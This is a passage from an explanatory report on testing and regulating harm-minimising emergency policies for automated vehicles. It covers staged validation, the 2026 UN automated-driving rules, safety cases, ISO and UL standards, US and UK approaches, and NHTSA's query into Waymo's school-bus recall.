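| 7. Wider release | 30 million miles with braking and steering | No failure in about 300 emergencies, and less total harm than full braking would have caused |

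The random cases in stage 1 have to be separate from the search, because the search is designed to find failures and so can't be used to estimate how often they occur. The tester should look at the worst case as well as the pass rate. Sakano and colleagues recommend analysing rare cases more closely when a policy's worst violation of a rule is far more severe than its average one.

Fifty-nine families may be more than anyone can devise for stage 2. Twenty would give an upper bound of 14% on the share of families that defeat the policy, which leaves considerable uncertainty about new types of emergency. If the track tests in stage 4 show that the simulator is wrong, the developer has to correct it and repeat the first three stages.

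The mark of 270 in stage 5 corresponds to 95% confidence that the policy activates falsely less than once per 10,000 miles. Silent running will also record about 30 real emergencies, and any type missing from the earlier tests should be added to those tests.

Stage 6 allows only braking because braking is easier to predict and check than swerving. Thirty emergencies without a failure put an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate. This is weak evidence, so the fleet should stay small and the fallback controller should remain in place. Most of the statistical evidence from real emergencies comes only in stage 7, when the public is already exposed to the policy. If one failure occurs in that stage, the required number of emergencies rises from about 300 to about 475, and the developer has to find the cause of the failure before continuing.

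After retraining, the new policy should go through the simulated stages again with new random cases and new withheld families, since the developer has now seen the old ones. It can repeat a smaller set of track tests if the car's hardware is unchanged. The count of road miles starts again from zero. If each version needs 30 million miles, a developer with a fleet the size of Waymo's would take about eight weeks to drive them, so it could release a new version every two months at most.

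## What must a developer show regulators, and what has road experience taught?

In many countries, a developer has to convince an authority that its test results justify putting the car on public roads. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules on how to do this for automated driving systems. The rules require the developer to argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk, but they set no maximum crash rate.

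### Two rules with different legal force

The forum, WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but its members include the US, China and Japan. It adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties because countries differ in how they let cars onto the market. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how the treaties differ. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. Once one participating country approves a type, the others accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also covers the US, Canada and China. It is a shared standard, and each country decides how much of it to put into law.

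The global technical regulation entered the UN's registry on 24 June 2026, according to a meeting report in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July opens a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier start date, roughly a month after the vote. The number 185 is also provisional, since the notice prints it in square brackets.

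### What the developer has to document

The developer must run a *safety management system*, the company's procedure for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last car is retired. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January 2026 draft, describes regular internal and external audits of this system. For a harm-minimising policy, an auditor might ask who can change the weight given to pedestrian injuries and which tests the company repeats after a change.

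The developer must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It must describe the operational design domain, identify the hazards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is a "competent and careful human driver", which is closer to Waymo's model of an attentive driver than to the average driver in crash statistics. Draft guidance treats this driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it makes the comparison.

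Developers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. The final amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) require the manufacturer to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools. If a developer has checked its simulator only against track tests of braking on dry asphalt, those checks can't support a claim about swerving in the rain, even if the simulator produces plausible pictures of it. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests if they doubt the evidence.

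Regulators can also run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. Tests outside the domain are particularly useful for a learned policy, because its estimates there may not be supported by any training data.

Another proposal in the same guidance calls for a root-cause analysis if the car crashes during the manufacturer's tests. If the system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer has to show how it corrected the problem before approval. This is harder for a neural network than for a faulty brake valve. An engineer can report that the network overestimated the return from swerving, but that doesn't explain why it did. Even if she retrains the network until it brakes in a replay of the crash, it might still swerve in a slightly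 different case.

Developers must keep reporting safety events after approval. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the design domain among the events to report after release. Every swerve by an emergency policy could therefore be reportable, including false alarms. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The car must also record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which would cover all of a six-second emergency like those of Merola and colleagues.

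The framework also assumes that the software does not learn while the car is in use. A policy's weights therefore stay fixed until the developer releases an update, so an authority can at least approve a specific version.

### Causing a crash or making it milder

Two provisions in the draft that Sidley quotes bear directly on harm-minimising policies. The first is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The second is that, when a collision cannot be avoided, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The second provision comes close to requiring what a harm function rewards, but it includes no scale for comparing injuries.

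The provision with the words "aim to" probably imposes the weaker duty. The UN's rules for driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, use "shall" for firm requirements and "shall aim to" for those a system may not always be able to meet. If the same distinction applies here, the two provisions can conflict.

For example, suppose a lorry pulls out illegally and the car will hit it at 50 km/h even under full braking. The car could swerve and scrape a vehicle in the next lane at 15 km/h. The swerve does less harm, but it involves a driver who would otherwise have passed safely. An authority could reasonably say that the swerve caused that collision, and that the firm duty not to cause one takes priority. A developer should settle this with the authority before training, because a policy that minimises total harm will learn such swerves wherever they lower its harm score. The rule they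 agree on would also have to respect the legal limits on weighing one person against another.

The drafters also discussed whose harm counts. GlobalAutoRegs' meeting report describes a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours among its traffic scenarios, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

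The rules apply to systems that can do all the driving within their design domain. An emergency policy can't, so an authority would assess it together with the ordinary driving policy and the switch between them. That is awkward if a supplier sells the emergency policy to several carmakers. In October 2026, British officials submitted a paper on approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicle (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments of the same product. However, they warn that the requirements are hard to divide, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

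### Is a documented argument enough?

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The remark appears in the meeting report attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Orientation slides for the 20th ADS IWG and 17th GRVA ADS Workshop* (2026).

This choice makes sense because developers can train for a test once it is public. A policy might pass fifty standard emergencies and fail in one that wasn't tested, much as imitation policies that mastered a second simulated town failed at roundabouts. A safety case can also address hazards specific to one design, such as a camera that can't see the next lane. The international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, welcomed the approach because it leaves room for innovation, though their members also have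 an interest in flexible rules.

The weakness is that two authorities can judge the same evidence differently. One might accept 300 simulated emergencies without a failure, while another might require 3,000. Under the 1958 agreement, a developer could apply to the more lenient authority and then sell the car in the other country. The guidance may do little to prevent this. A European Commission proposal would have manufacturers justify the number of scenarios used to test the fallback response, but it removes earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

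Regulation No. 185 also has gaps. Britain listed requirements that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to an earlier EU draft because it considered an audit insufficient for checking that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and wanted tests on that country's roads as well.

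Japan raised the problem of learned drivers directly in an October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan points out that engineers can see little of how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and have difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. It proposes that the drafting group first identify the issues, then discuss possible special requirements, and only then consider amendments. The group's deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

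Regulators can also combine tests with arguments. The EU's existing regulation for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests, and supplements them with the manufacturer's documentation. China is preparing a national rule based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to its representative in the proceedings in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For a harm-minimising policy, an authority could sensibly require a safety case and also test the policy in emergencies that the authority chooses and keeps secret. The UN rules allow such tests, but authorities in some countries may be more willing to run them than those in others.

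### Standards for learned components

Industry standards provide some of the detail that the UN rules leave out. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera that works as designed may fail to show a car beside the rear door, and a network that runs correctly may make the car swerve for a shadow. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

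UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning and training data, and it requires independent assessment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show when an assumption in the safety case is false. For example, if the case assumes one false activation per 10,000 miles, the developer must keep counting false activations after release. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark either.

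ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives the most specific guidance on learned components. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data, and assemble evidence that the component meets them. Much of the data for a policy trained in a simulator consists of generated scenarios, so the developer would have to explain, for example, why the next lane was occupied in a tenth of them and whether that matches rush-hour traffic.

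ISO/DTS 5083, a related draft standard on automated driving, includes examples of using collision rates for validation and of supporting assumptions about injury risk with evidence. The injury-risk examples apply directly to a harm function, because its injury curve is such an assumption. None of these standards offers a method for proving that a network will behave well in a new type of emergency.

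The European Commission has tested some possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large study of ordinary drivers. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators would need recalibrating for a harm-minimising policy. For example, the braking policy of Wang and colleagues uses up some of the gap in front to protect the vehicle behind, so a short following distance could mean it is working correctly.

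Retraining is another difficulty. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. That would save a lot of work and seems reasonable for a new map or display. But retraining changes the model's weights, and therefore its driving policy, so the authority should at least see new test results.

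### The United States and the United Kingdom

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet exists for automated driving systems. NHTSA mainly intervenes after vehicles are on the road, by investigating possible defects and overseeing recalls. Unless a state asks for more, a developer could therefore release a harm-minimising policy without showing the government its harm function.

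The US helped draft the global technical regulation and voted for it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the US is therefore expected to begin its own process for adopting the regulation, and to give written reasons if it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into law. Federal standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case requires judgement. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, with chapters planned on safety cases, management systems and testing. Comments are open until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules.

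Britain is setting up a system in which vehicles need permission before they can drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act followed a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed that a vehicle first receive technical approval and then authorisation to drive itself.

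The commissions had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. Others raised the fair distribution of risk, which matters for any policy that minimises total harm because it could reduce injuries overall while increasing them for cyclists. Comparing only the policy's total with that of a careful driver would not reveal this.

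### A safety case for an emergency policy

Suppose a developer wants approval for an emergency policy that uses cameras and can both brake and steer. Its top claim might be:

*On urban roads at up to 60 km/h, in daylight, this version of the policy poses no unreasonable risk, and cars that use it cause less injury in total than the same cars would by braking fully in every emergency.*

The table breaks this claim into parts. The numbers come from the staged test programme described earlier.

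| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Can current methods support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | It ranks every listed pair of outcomes correctly | Comparisons worked out from the weights; an injury curve for each kind of road user | Yes, for the listed pairs |
| Reward | It leaves out no outcome that matters | A complete list of what can happen on the road | **No** |
| Behaviour | The policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of familiar emergencies | 3,000 new simulated cases without a failure; track tests that confirm the simulator | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
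| Behaviour | It does less harm on average than full braking in new types of emergency | Results from a representative sample of types left out of training | **No** |
| Behaviour | Its expected harm in an unavoidable crash is never higher than with full braking | A proof for the whole emergency, with an accurate crash model | **No** |
| Takeover | It activates falsely less than once per 10,000 miles | 3 million miles of silent running with no more than 270 false activations | Yes |
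| Takeover | A check rejects every manoeuvre that would do more harm than the fallback | Reliable limits on errors about grip, sensing and other drivers | **No**, if the policy can swerve |
| Monitoring | The developer learns of every activation and crash | Recorded data; staged activations to test the reporting | Yes |
| Monitoring | A repair removes a fault without creating another | New tests of the fault and its variants; enough clean encounters on the road | **Only for common situations** |

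Two of the gaps exist because nobody can list every outcome or every type of emergency in advance. Reed (2021) adds that no training set can include every rare collision, and that exposure to many cases does not give a car ethical principles for new ones. The proof is out of reach mainly because camera networks are too large, and the check on swerves is out of reach mainly because the crash predictions are too uncertain.

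The top claim needs all nine sub-claims, so this safety case fails as written. A developer could claim less by limiting the policy to deciding how hard to brake, based on a few measured distances and speeds. The policy would then be small enough to test exhaustively on rounded inputs. It also couldn't steer into a bystander, which removes many of the outcomes the reward might have missed. The claim about new types of emergency would remain unresolved, and the car would lose the benefit of steering.

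An honest developer would also include the unsupported rows in the safety case, along with the limits that compensate for them, such as a small fleet or a lower top speed. The authority then judges whether those limits make the remaining risk reasonable.

### A repair that may not have worked

Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates the last row of the table. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove past anyway. The case concerns an unusual traffic situation and an attempted repair, but is not known to involve a harm score.

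The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo updated its software and told the regulator that every affected car had the fix by November. In December, it formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for the defect.

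On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall solved the problem. Most of the violations happened after the date on which Waymo reported the fix complete. The company replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026.

NHTSA has not yet found that the repair failed. The later violations may have had a different cause, which the query is meant to determine. The absence of citations is consistent with Waymo's later improvements having solved the problem. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it, and schools were closed for part of the period without citations. The number of stopped buses the cars met, and how many they passed illegally, would be much better evidence.

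A developer could feasibly collect that evidence. Suppose the cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 500 before a repair. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 5,000, the developer would need 15,000 encounters without a violation. If 3,000 cars each met a stopped bus every other school day, this would take ten school days. The developer would have to find every violation, including any in which the software didn't recognise the bus, so it would need a source of information besides the software's detections. In Austin and Atlanta, the schools supplied that information.

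Checking a repair to an emergency policy would take far longer. If the fault appears only in a type of emergency that occurs once per million miles, even a fleet the size of Waymo's would need about a year and a half to encounter 300 such emergencies. In the meantime, the developer would have to rely on simulations of the emergency, which may use the same simulator as the original tests that missed the fault.
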